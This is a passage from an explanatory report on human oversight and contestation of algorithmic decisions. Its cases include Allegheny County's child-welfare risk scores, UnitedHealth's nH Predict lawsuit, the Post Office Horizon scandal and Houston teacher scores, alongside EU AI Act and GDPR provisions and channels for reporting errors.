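The direction of the error mattered more than experience. After adjusting for other features of the case, cases whose scores were too low were 12 percentage points more likely to be investigated than cases correctly given the same score. Cases whose scores were too high were only about 4 points less likely to be investigated. Staff offset errors that might have left a child in danger much more than errors that might have led to an unnecessary investigation. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate unnecessarily than miss abuse, and that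 overestimates may also be harder to recognise. Some overestimates may not have been errors at the time, because the researchers recalculated the scores later, when the county's information about who was involved in a case had sometimes changed.

### The racial gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), a different team led by a different Cheng, examined what would have happened without the staff in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They compared what staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the county investigated every referral with a score of at least 15 and no others.

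| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Staff narrowed the gap by overriding the score in both directions. They declined to investigate 22.3% of all the Black children referred and 17.6% of the white children even though the score called for it. They also investigated some children when the score did not call for it, about 13% of the Black children and 19.5% of the white children according to the published totals.

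The drop from 20 points to 9 is measured against a policy the county never used. The cut-off also matters. The staff's gap was narrower than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 to 20, but 15 gives nearly the widest gap in that range. Compared with the period before the tool, the gap fell by only about two points, and other things changed in those years.

The county credits the tool. Its 2024 summary cites research in which the gap for the highest-risk referrals shrank from 10.6 points to 1.8 after the tool was introduced. The two accounts can both be right, because the county compares staff using the tool with staff working without it, while Cheng and colleagues compare staff using the tool with the tool alone.

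A narrower gap isn't necessarily fairer, because children in one group may need help more often. The hypothetical policy was more accurate than the staff on the outcomes the tool predicts, at 51.0% against 46.5%. But staff told the researchers that those outcomes were poor measures of danger. For example, divorcing parents report each other out of spite, and those reports count as repeat referrals. The county stopped predicting repeat referrals in 2018. When screeners decide, they ask whether there is food in the fridge and whether the parents are using drugs.

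The researchers watched one screener handle a family with a score of 20. The screener wanted to close the referral because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would do no good. Closing such a case could count as an error by the tool's measure, but the screener thought that what the score measured no longer mattered.

Even in this office, some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it, according to interviews described in the county's summary. Few understood how the tool calculated its results, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out.

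### When staff explain the score away

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado. Such transcripts are rarer than interviews and statistics, and they record the moment of decision, which those leave out. The county used a different tool, also with a scale of 1 to 20. In a randomised trial, only some teams could see the score, and they were supposed to look at it after an initial discussion and then take it into account.

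The tool's score changed a team's decision in only two cases. In both, the team had planned to take no action and became more cautious after seeing a high score. When a score matched the team's view, nobody in the transcripts questioned it. Somebody said that it "makes sense" and the team moved on. When a score differed from the team's view, caseworkers looked for a reason to discount it, such as old allegations, too much weight on alcohol, or a fact about the family that the tool lacked. They found scores in the middle of the scale useless, because a score of 12, for example, didn't tell them whether to investigate.

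Some of the reasons were good. Caseworkers knew, for instance, that a family already had a social worker, or that the report came from a parent in a custody fight. Other reasons were based on mistakes about the tool. Several caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records.

These teams had plenty of practical freedom and spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral, but their overrides are weak evidence of whether they could recognise a bad score. A team that accepts every score it agrees with and dismisses nearly every score it doesn't will override the tool whether the mistake is the tool's or its own. The order of events protected the caseworkers' independent judgement, as designers of such procedures hope, but it also made the tool unlikely to correct that judgement. The sample is small, the caseworkers knew that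 researchers were filming them, and the tool was new. Even so, the transcripts are a reason not to treat a high override rate as a sign of good oversight.

### When overriding is costly

The dispute over nH Predict concerns people who allegedly had much less room to disagree with the tool. Made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, it estimates how many days of care a patient will need, typically in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. It compares the patient with about six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth sells private plans under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and its staff decide when a plan stops paying for a patient's care.

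*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes what happened to the family of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites the health news site STAT, which reported from internal documents that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

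For a predicted stay of 20 days, a 1% margin is less than five hours. The target may have applied to an average over many patients, but that would leave only a little more room. A coordinator with 50 such patients would have 1,000 predicted days and a margin of ten days. Two patients who each stayed five days longer than predicted would use up that margin, and the coordinator would then have to offset each extra day by shortening another patient's stay. Under such a target, staff could keep their formal right to disagree with the prediction but almost never use it.

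UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, and no court has ruled on whether it does. The surviving claims are contractual. The plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say that an algorithm made them instead. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this care, but not the source code. The personnel records are probably more informative than the code about whether staff were free to override the tool.

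The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests the tool may have contributed, but the company could have changed other policies at the same time.

The "90% error rate" that press coverage often gives the tool comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with nothing known about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be far lower than 90%. It could also be high, since many sick people with good cases never appeal.

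A trial is at least a year away. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action and sets a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing about which defences UnitedHealth may raise (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

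Sometimes a worker can't find anyone with the power to override a system's decision. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a November report for the research group AI Now, opens with Susan, a nurse who arrives for a shift she had asked not to work, after failing all week to find anyone on staff who can overrule the scheduling system. Susan is a fictional composite of nurses' experiences, so her week illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. Wells and Park also report that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

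### Does human oversight excuse a faulty system?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to check government algorithms, and argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can make matters worse.

Green begins by observing that governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will review its output. That description is hard to dispute, though human review is rarely the only safeguard. Allegheny County, for example, also commissioned outside evaluations and gave researchers its data.

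Green then argues that people can't oversee algorithms reliably, and in a passage that Cheng and colleagues quote, he writes that the "vast majority of research" supports this. Allegheny is the best counterexample, and Cheng and colleagues present it as one, but it is limited. The screeners had the original records, independent training and a fairly easy way to disagree, yet they still investigated 57% of the families whom the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. Green's premise looks too strong as a universal claim, but about right for a reviewer who has little time and nothing to check the output against.

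The most contentious step in the argument is the claim that the promise of oversight makes a faulty system acceptable. On this view, officials and the public relax because a human is in charge, and an agency adopts a tool it would otherwise have rejected. If the human check doesn't work, the oversight rule has increased the number of bad decisions. One reply is that decisions may be worse without the tool. The county says that before it had the tool, its screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and left one in four of the highest-risk ones uninvestigated. A flawed tool with imperfect reviewers could still improve on that. It is also very hard to test whether oversight rules cause agencies to adopt worse tools, because nobody can observe what the same agency would have done without the rule.

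Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The agency could gather that evidence by running a trial with planted errors beforehand or starting with a small pilot. It could object that such evidence often comes only from real use, as it did in Allegheny, but a trial or pilot seems a modest requirement before staff use a score to decide which families to investigate.

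### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

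She argues that designers, managers and operators share control over an automated system, often in ways that none of them fully understands. But people looking for someone to hold responsible still expect to find one person who was in charge at the time. The operator is the most visible candidate, and so takes more of the blame than their control justifies.

It is fair to hold operators responsible in proportion to their control. Sometimes they do have real control, and a doctor who signs a note without reading it has failed at something within the doctor's power. Accountability can also make people more careful, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reduced automation bias. But responsibility should differ when control does, and a doctor with ten minutes for a note has more control than a nurse who can't find anyone to overrule the schedule.

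Blame doesn't have to stop at the nearest person. The nH Predict plaintiffs sued the companies, and the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose who sat on its internal AI review board and what that board did about the tool. Elish chose accidents that illustrate misplaced blame, so her cases show that it happens but not how often.

Blame also affects decisions before anything goes wrong. In the earlier calculation, a worker who expects punishment for a bad override but not for a bad acceptance has a higher $k$ and will defer more. If the organisation blames workers for both, they have a reason to check every output closely but may not have the time. Telling staff that they are responsible therefore does little unless they also get the means to act on that responsibility.

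### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine, hiring and public benefits. It divides this duty between the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design and build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

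Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that under Article 26, which covers deployers, a hospital must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. It must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Together, the two articles come closer to giving overseers practical freedom than a right to override alone would. The requirement of "authority" should rule out Susan's situation for any system the Act covers, and a regulator could read "support" to include enough time. But neither article sets a minimum time for each case, forbids targets tied to the system's predictions or requires the deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch. The provision on automation bias requires only awareness, which may achieve little, since wrong advice misled even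 trained physicians in Amoei and colleagues' trial. Green's objection therefore still partly applies to the Act, because a deployer might comply with both articles even if its overseers rarely catch errors.

None of these duties applies yet. Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 as the starting date, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

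### What an override leaves in place

A successful override can make a fault harder to see. In Allegheny, staff investigated the highest-risk families about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right. A manager who looked only at the final decisions would have had little reason to suspect the tool.

Meanwhile, the fault continued. Cheng and colleagues date the wrong scores from August 2016 to December 2017, while Cheng and Chouldechova say the county did not fix the problem until February 2019. On either account, screeners spent well over a year making up for errors they didn't know existed. Each good decision helped one family, but the next call could still bring up a score calculated with missing records.

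## What counts as grounds for overturning a machine's decision

In this invented example, an insurer uses a model to decide whether to keep paying for rehabilitation after a hip operation. The model estimates the probability that a patient will walk unaided within three months, and the insurer keeps paying if the estimate is above 50%. For one patient the estimate is 41%, so the insurer stops paying. Her physiotherapist, who has worked with her every day, thinks she will walk unaided by then.

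The physiotherapist can't override the model because he has no power to approve the stay himself. He has to contest the decision by giving the insurer reasons to reverse it. The patient could also seek *recourse*, which means changing her circumstances to get a different result. She could practise until she walks further, and then apply again. Seeking recourse means treating the refusal as right when the insurer made it, whereas the physiotherapist contests it because he believes it was wrong.

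Computer scientists have developed a detailed theory of recourse, with formal definitions and algorithms. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to do the same for contestation in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

### Wrong about the person, wrong on the facts, or wrong nearby

Freiesleben and his co-authors judge a decision by the decision maker's own aims. The insurer wants to pay for patients who will walk again. Let $y$ be 1 if this patient will walk again and 0 if she won't. The ideal decision, $d^*$, is to pay exactly when $y$ is 1.

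Nobody can know $y$ in advance, so the insurer sets a threshold $\tau$, here 0.5, and accepts that it will make some mistakes. Let $x$ stand for the patient's true measurements and $p(x)$ for the true share of patients with those measurements who walk again. The best decision on those facts, $d$, is to pay if $p(x)$ is above the threshold. But the insurer has only the model's estimate, $\hat p$, and the measurements in its records, $\tilde x$, which may contain mistakes. Its actual decision, $\hat d$, depends on those:

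$$d^*=y,\qquad d=1\ \text{if}\ p(x)>\tau,\qquad \hat d=1\ \text{if}\ \hat p(\tilde x)>\tau.$$

The refusal is wrong about the person if $\hat d$ differs from $d^*$, meaning that she would have walked. It is wrong about what the facts warrant if $\hat d$ differs from $d$. A decision can be wrong in one way and right in the other. If 41 of every 100 patients with her measurements walk again, the facts warrant refusing all 100, even though the refusal is wrong about 41 of them.

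A much weaker complaint is that the model would make an unwarranted decision about another patient with similar measurements. Freiesleben's team call this "somewhere contestability". The complaint that the model's estimate is wrong for such a patient, even if no decision would change, is weaker still. Most models have errors like these, so finding one is weak evidence that the insurer should reverse this refusal.

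### What explanation tools can establish

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would give people grounds to contest decisions. The idea is that an explanation reveals something that conflicts with common sense, and the conflict exposes a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a model they trained on German loan data. It refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks, and the counterfactual explanation was that it would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME, which estimates how each input pushes the score up or down, also showed that asking for more money helped. (The model was a decision tree grown without limits. It was right 68% of the time on data where approving everybody would have been right 70% of the time, so it can't have been hard to catch out.)

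Something is clearly wrong with that model. But the applicant still can't tell whether the mistake was refusing 1,344 or approving 1,382.

Freiesleben's team use a toy example of a lender to generalize the argument. Each applicant has a score $x$ between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repayment, so the lender should approve people who score 0.5 or more. The lender's model instead estimates $2x$ for scores below 0.5 and $2-2x$ for the rest, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. The table follows their three examples, with one figure slightly changed. The third tool, Anchors, looks for a rule under which the model's decision almost never changes.

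| Tool | Applicant's score | What looks wrong | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | The model would approve a very similar applicant at 0.26 | Refuse | Refuse |
| LIME | 0.60 | A higher score lowers the estimate | Approve | Approve |
| Anchors | 0.55 | The model approves everyone from 0.25 to 0.75, but a score below 0.5 is reason enough to refuse | Approve | Approve |

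Each complaint identifies a real fault, but each applicant got the right decision. For example, the model's error about the person at 0.26 doesn't give the person at 0.20 grounds for overturning their own decision. In the LIME example, the model's decisions are correct for everyone within 0.1 of the applicant, and only its estimates are inaccurate.

The argument works for counterfactuals and LIME, but it is less convincing for Anchors. The applicant in that example scores 0.55, so the rule about scores below 0.5 doesn't cover them. If a correct rule did cover the applicant and the model decided against the rule, the decision would be wrong for that applicant, and nobody would need an anchor to prove it. Professional knowledge often takes the form of such rules. For example, a doctor who knows that a certain finding always requires admission can contest a discharge by pointing to the finding.

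### Three stronger grounds

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. To see how they work, suppose the insurer's model uses two measurements, the distance the patient can walk in metres ($m$) and the number of falls she has had in the past year ($f$):

$$\hat p = 0.50 + 0.005\,m - 0.12\,f.$$

Her record shows that she can walk 30 metres and has fallen twice, which gives an estimate of $0.50+0.15-0.24=0.41$. Recourse would mean practising until she can walk 50 metres, which would raise the estimate to 0.51.

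One ground for contesting the refusal is that equally good models disagree. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices would have produced other models with about the same accuracy. Researchers call such a collection a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. Suppose the insurer trains ten models in the same way, and six would refuse this patient while four would pay. If the facts warrant paying, six of the models are wrong about her. If they warrant refusing, four are. Either way, a model that comes out of this process has at least about a 40% chance of being wrong about what her measurements warrant:

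$$\Pr(\text{wrong})\ \ge\ \min(0.6,\,0.4)=0.4.$$

That is a serious doubt, and the insurer ought to tell her about it. But this lower limit is the smaller of two shares that add up to one, so it can't exceed a half. Disagreement among models therefore can't show on its own that the refusal is more likely wrong than right. It is a better reason to have a person take a fresh look at the case than to reverse the decision.

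A wrong input is a stronger ground. Suppose one of the two falls belongs to another patient with the same surname. With one fall, the estimate is 0.53 and the insurer should pay. The insurer can hardly object without questioning the model it relied on to refuse her. But not every mistake in a record is enough to overturn a refusal. If the record had instead understated her walking distance by five metres, correcting it would raise the estimate only to 0.435, and the refusal would stand. The physiotherapist therefore has to prove the true value and find out what estimate the model gives with it. For this reason, Freiesleben's team want people to have *what-if access*, the ability to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

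The third ground is that the model left out decisive evidence. Suppose the record and the 41% are both correct, but the physiotherapist has seen the patient climb a flight of stairs, which the model can't take into account. Suppose 60% of patients who go on to walk unaided can climb stairs at this stage, compared with 20% of those who don't. Of 100 patients with the same record, 41 will walk unaided, and about 25 of them can climb stairs now. The other 59 won't, and about 12 of them can climb stairs now. So about 68% of the 37 who can climb stairs will walk unaided, which is well above the threshold.

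This ground rests on the principle that a decision should use all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are perfect, decisions that use more evidence lead to no more mistakes on average than decisions that use less. In the proof, wrongful refusals and wasted payments count equally, which fits a threshold of 50%. An insurer with a threshold of 90% in effect treats a wasted payment as nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and the result then holds only if wasted payments are given nine times the weight.

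In practice, the physiotherapist will rarely have figures like 60% and 20%, and the insurer has no model that includes stairs. He has to persuade someone that the stairs matter enough to move her past the threshold, usually without a number to set against the insurer's.

| Ground | What the physiotherapist can supply | What he needs from the insurer or vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree | Nothing | The other models' answers |
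| An input is wrong | Proof of the true value | The recorded value and a second run of the model |
| Decisive evidence was left out | The evidence and an argument for its weight | A list of what the model already counts |

An expert who sees only a model's output can contest its decision most effectively with evidence the model left out. The expert still has to know what the model includes, because a fact that has already raised or lowered the score shouldn't count twice. Experts can easily get this wrong, as caseworkers in Douglas County did when they wrongly assumed that their tool used criminal records. Experts can also find wrong inputs if they can see the record, as call screeners in Allegheny County could.

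### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

Most people who contest a decision ask for a review before they get a reversal, and a review should require less evidence than a reversal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, build their account on this distinction, counting information as grounds for contesting a decision if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that somebody ought to look again. Counterfactuals can sometimes meet that standard.

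Huang and Grote are most persuasive about decisions that depend on something the decision maker has no right to consider. The counterfactual "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" describes how the model treated this applicant, so his complaint is about this decision and doesn't rely on an error elsewhere. He doesn't have to show that he would have been good at the job or that race was the main reason for the rejection. In one of their examples, Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. An employer who tells him only about the experience gives him useful career advice but conceals his grounds for complaint.

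Huang and Grote conclude that people should be able to put their own what-if questions to the model, because an organisation that picks the explanations can pick harmless ones. They would limit the number of questions, since enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. But a limit makes discrimination harder to find. A model might treat a non-white woman no better if she were white or if she were a man, but better if she were a white man. Ruling this out requires testing characteristics in combination as well as singly. If each characteristic can be switched only one way, three characteristics require seven tests and ten require 1,023.

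Counterfactuals can also show an expert what to check. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have done so if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned that vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so that pattern shouldn't apply to him. The model left this evidence out, and the counterfactual helped him see that it mattered. However, thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction might be right for a different reason. Showing that a model relied on a bad reason doesn't show that its answer was wrong, and it takes medical knowledge to tell whether it was.

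In the rehabilitation case, the explanation "with one fewer fall, we would have paid" is useless as recourse because the patient can't undo a fall. It does give the physiotherapist a reason to check whether the falls were recorded correctly. But Huang and Grote point out that reading the whole record is a much more reliable way to find a wrong input than hoping a counterfactual will mention it.

The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Freiesleben's team deliberately leave discrimination aside, so they don't disagree with Kenji. Under both accounts, people should be able to see their own data and query the model, and counterfactuals alone are not enough. The accounts differ on how much evidence a person needs. The problem with the lower standard is that almost everyone could demand a review if any error near their case were enough. Huang and Grote's "serious possibility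 of error" therefore has to mean more than that, and they leave how much more to local law and practice.

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the insurer wants to pay for the right patients and will change its mind when it sees good evidence, although they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial. Huang and Grote, by contrast, assume from the start that an organisation may prefer not to discover its mistakes. If it does, the outcome can depend on what each side has to prove.

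### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Sub-postmasters run local post office branches in the UK. From 1999, the Post Office required them to use Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Horizon was producing false shortfalls, but when it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), there were reportedly more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

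Horizon had no AI in it, but the sub-postmasters were in much the same position as an expert with output-only access. They knew their branches, what they had sold and whether they had taken any money, and they could see that the total on the screen didn't match. But they had no access to Fujitsu's log of known errors, and they did not know that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. Staff on the Post Office's helpline told many of them that nobody else was having problems.

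In the framework's terms, the sub-postmasters complained of a wrong input. That should be the easiest kind of complaint to prove, but English law made it very hard. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", as the Law Gazette recounts, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data-entry mistakes, which was not true of Horizon's errors.

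After the repeal, the courts fell back on an old presumption about machines, which works like this:

1. The prosecution produces a computer record, such as a shortfall in a branch's accounts.
2. The court presumes that the computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.
3. The defendant has to find such evidence.
4. If the defendant succeeds, the burden moves back to the prosecution, which has to prove that the system was working, as the Expert Witness Institute explains.

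The sub-postmasters failed at the third step. The Law Commission had already asked, in a passage quoted in Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, how a defendant could produce evidence "without any knowledge of the working of the machine", and suggested that courts might therefore accept very little evidence. In practice, they often demanded much more. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters had neither the computing nor the forensic accounting skills to find the faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon was to blame. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds of others by statute in May 2024.

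The rise in convictions could itself have been evidence. By Mayer Brown's figures, there were about eight a year in the 11 years before 1999 (90 in total, most of them after Horizon was first used in 1996) and more than 50 a year afterwards. Either sub-postmasters had suddenly become much less honest or something else had changed. But each defendant knew mainly about one branch, while the Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions itself, knew about all the branches.

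### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice began to review the presumption in January 2025 with *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence that closed that April. In the accompanying press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, it also warned that because courts rely on computers constantly, trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked.

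In early 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption and allow computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). This seems a good answer to the worry about delay, because defendants would leave most routine records unchallenged and prosecutors would have to defend only the disputed ones. The Conservative front bench agreed that the presumption had to be abolished. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules on computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

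The sponsors withdrew the proposal on 10 March 2026. According to Lord Arbuthnot, the minister preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. In the same debate, recorded on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. Any new procedure will have to address this problem, because the right to challenge a record is little use to someone who can't get the error log.

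Progress since then has been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on evidence from computers under Part 20 of the Rules, which covers hearsay. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee signed in June and which mostly took effect in October, left Part 20 unchanged. The committee also agreed, at its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is common law too, so new rules probably couldn't abolish it, though they could perhaps make it easier to challenge, for example by requiring earlier disclosure.

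The Post Office is opposing an appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program it distributed on floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House that there are fewer than 30 Capture convictions. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that the convictions are unsafe.

In the United States, too, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for now on a proposed federal rule about machine-generated evidence. The committee plans to study the issue further.

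The presumption that a computer was working properly is even less suitable for AI than it was for Horizon. Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the call for evidence, argued that the presumption is outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities. The insurer's model, for example, can be in perfect working order and still refuse 41 of every 100 patients who would have walked. A court that presumes the model was working properly therefore learns almost nothing about whether its decision on a particular patient was right.

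### The Houston teachers

The burden of proof worked differently in a Texas lawsuit. The Houston school district bought "value-added" scores from the software company SAS, which kept its method secret. The scores estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, compared with a statistical model's predictions for those pupils. The district treated low scores as a reason to dismiss teachers.

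The teachers' union and several teachers sued. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they had. The union's expert couldn't either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher. Even a proven mistake would not have been corrected promptly. The district had told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores.

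In May 2017, a federal judge allowed the central claim to go to trial. The US Constitution prevents a public employer from taking away a protected job without a fair procedure, and the judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

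The teachers won this without proving that any particular score was wrong. They argued that nobody could check the scores, so the district should not have used them to dismiss people. This ground differs in kind from the three in the framework, which all require evidence about the individual case. It is also the most useful to someone without access to the system. If the English courts had accepted a similar argument, the Post Office would have had to disclose Horizon's records or do without its figures.

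The case is limited as a precedent because it ended in a settlement, with no final judgment on the claim, and because the constitutional rule binds public employers but not private ones. The judge also left SAS's trade secrets protected. In his view, if a public body's secret method is incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to stop using the method for such decisions.

### What European law gives, and to whom

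European Union law includes some of these protections. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems.

| Provision | Who holds the right | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Anyone whose personal data an organisation processes | A copy of their data and, at least for fully automated decisions with serious effects, meaningful information about the logic involved |
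| GDPR, Article 22 | A person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to give their point of view, and the right to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly and adversely affects | A clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

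Article 15 helps most with wrong inputs. A patient who gets a copy of her data can see the second fall and say that it isn't hers. Article 22 helps with evidence the model left out, because the patient can give her point of view and mention the stairs. Neither article mentions disagreement among equally good models. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such disagreement falls under the right to an explanation, and that what-if access may too. They rely partly on a recital, an explanatory passage in the GDPR's preamble, under which organisations should minimise the risk of errors. Their reading is ambitious because recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties of their own.

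The EU's Court of Justice has so far interpreted broadly when these rights apply, but more narrowly what they provide. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In a 2025 case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court said that sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. That explanation is a counterfactual, which according to Freiesleben's team can rarely show that a decision was wrong.

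Article 22 is also limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a professional weighs the model's output and makes the decision, the person affected can't contest it under this article. That is reasonable when human oversight works. But an organisation may claim that a person decided even if a reviewer looked at each case for only a few seconds, and someone outside will struggle to show otherwise. Article 86 partly fills this gap, because it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. It gives a right to an explanation but doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision.

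All three provisions give rights to the person affected, so a professional can use them only when the system's decision is about the professional, as it was in Houston. The physiotherapist could help his patient ask for her data, and Huang and Grote would like case workers to do this because few patients know which questions to ask. But if he suspected that the insurer's model was counting other people's falls against twenty of his patients, none of these provisions would entitle him to their records, and each patient would have to ask for their own.

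## Channels for reporting errors

The physiotherapist can still report his suspicion about the insurer's model to someone with access to the records. A professional who works with an AI system may have up to four channels for this. The software may have a rating button beside each output, or a comment box for when a user overrides one. The employer probably has an incident system, where staff describe things that went wrong or nearly did. Regulators and external safety organisations also collect reports.

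| Channel | What it captures | What it costs the reporter | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating button | Whether one user liked one output, sometimes with a reason | A click or two, many times a day | The team that runs the tool, if anyone |
| Override comment | Why a user rejected one alert | A few typed words | Often nobody |
| Internal incident system | An account of something that harmed a person or could have | Several minutes, and possibly some blame | The employer's safety staff |
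| External registry or regulator | Mostly serious events, from many organisations | More time, and details the reporter may not have | Outside investigators, and sometimes the public |

Channels that are easy to use tend to collect many reports with little detail, while those that take more effort tend to collect a few detailed ones. Reports from these channels can't be used to measure how often a system is wrong, because people choose what to report.

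### Rating buttons

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs a language-model assistant inside its electronic records. Doctors ask it to summarise a patient's history, find an old result or draft part of a note. They can give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose a reason from a list and add a comment. The project team sorts the reports as they arrive and reviews them again at monthly meetings.

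*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians. They rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively.

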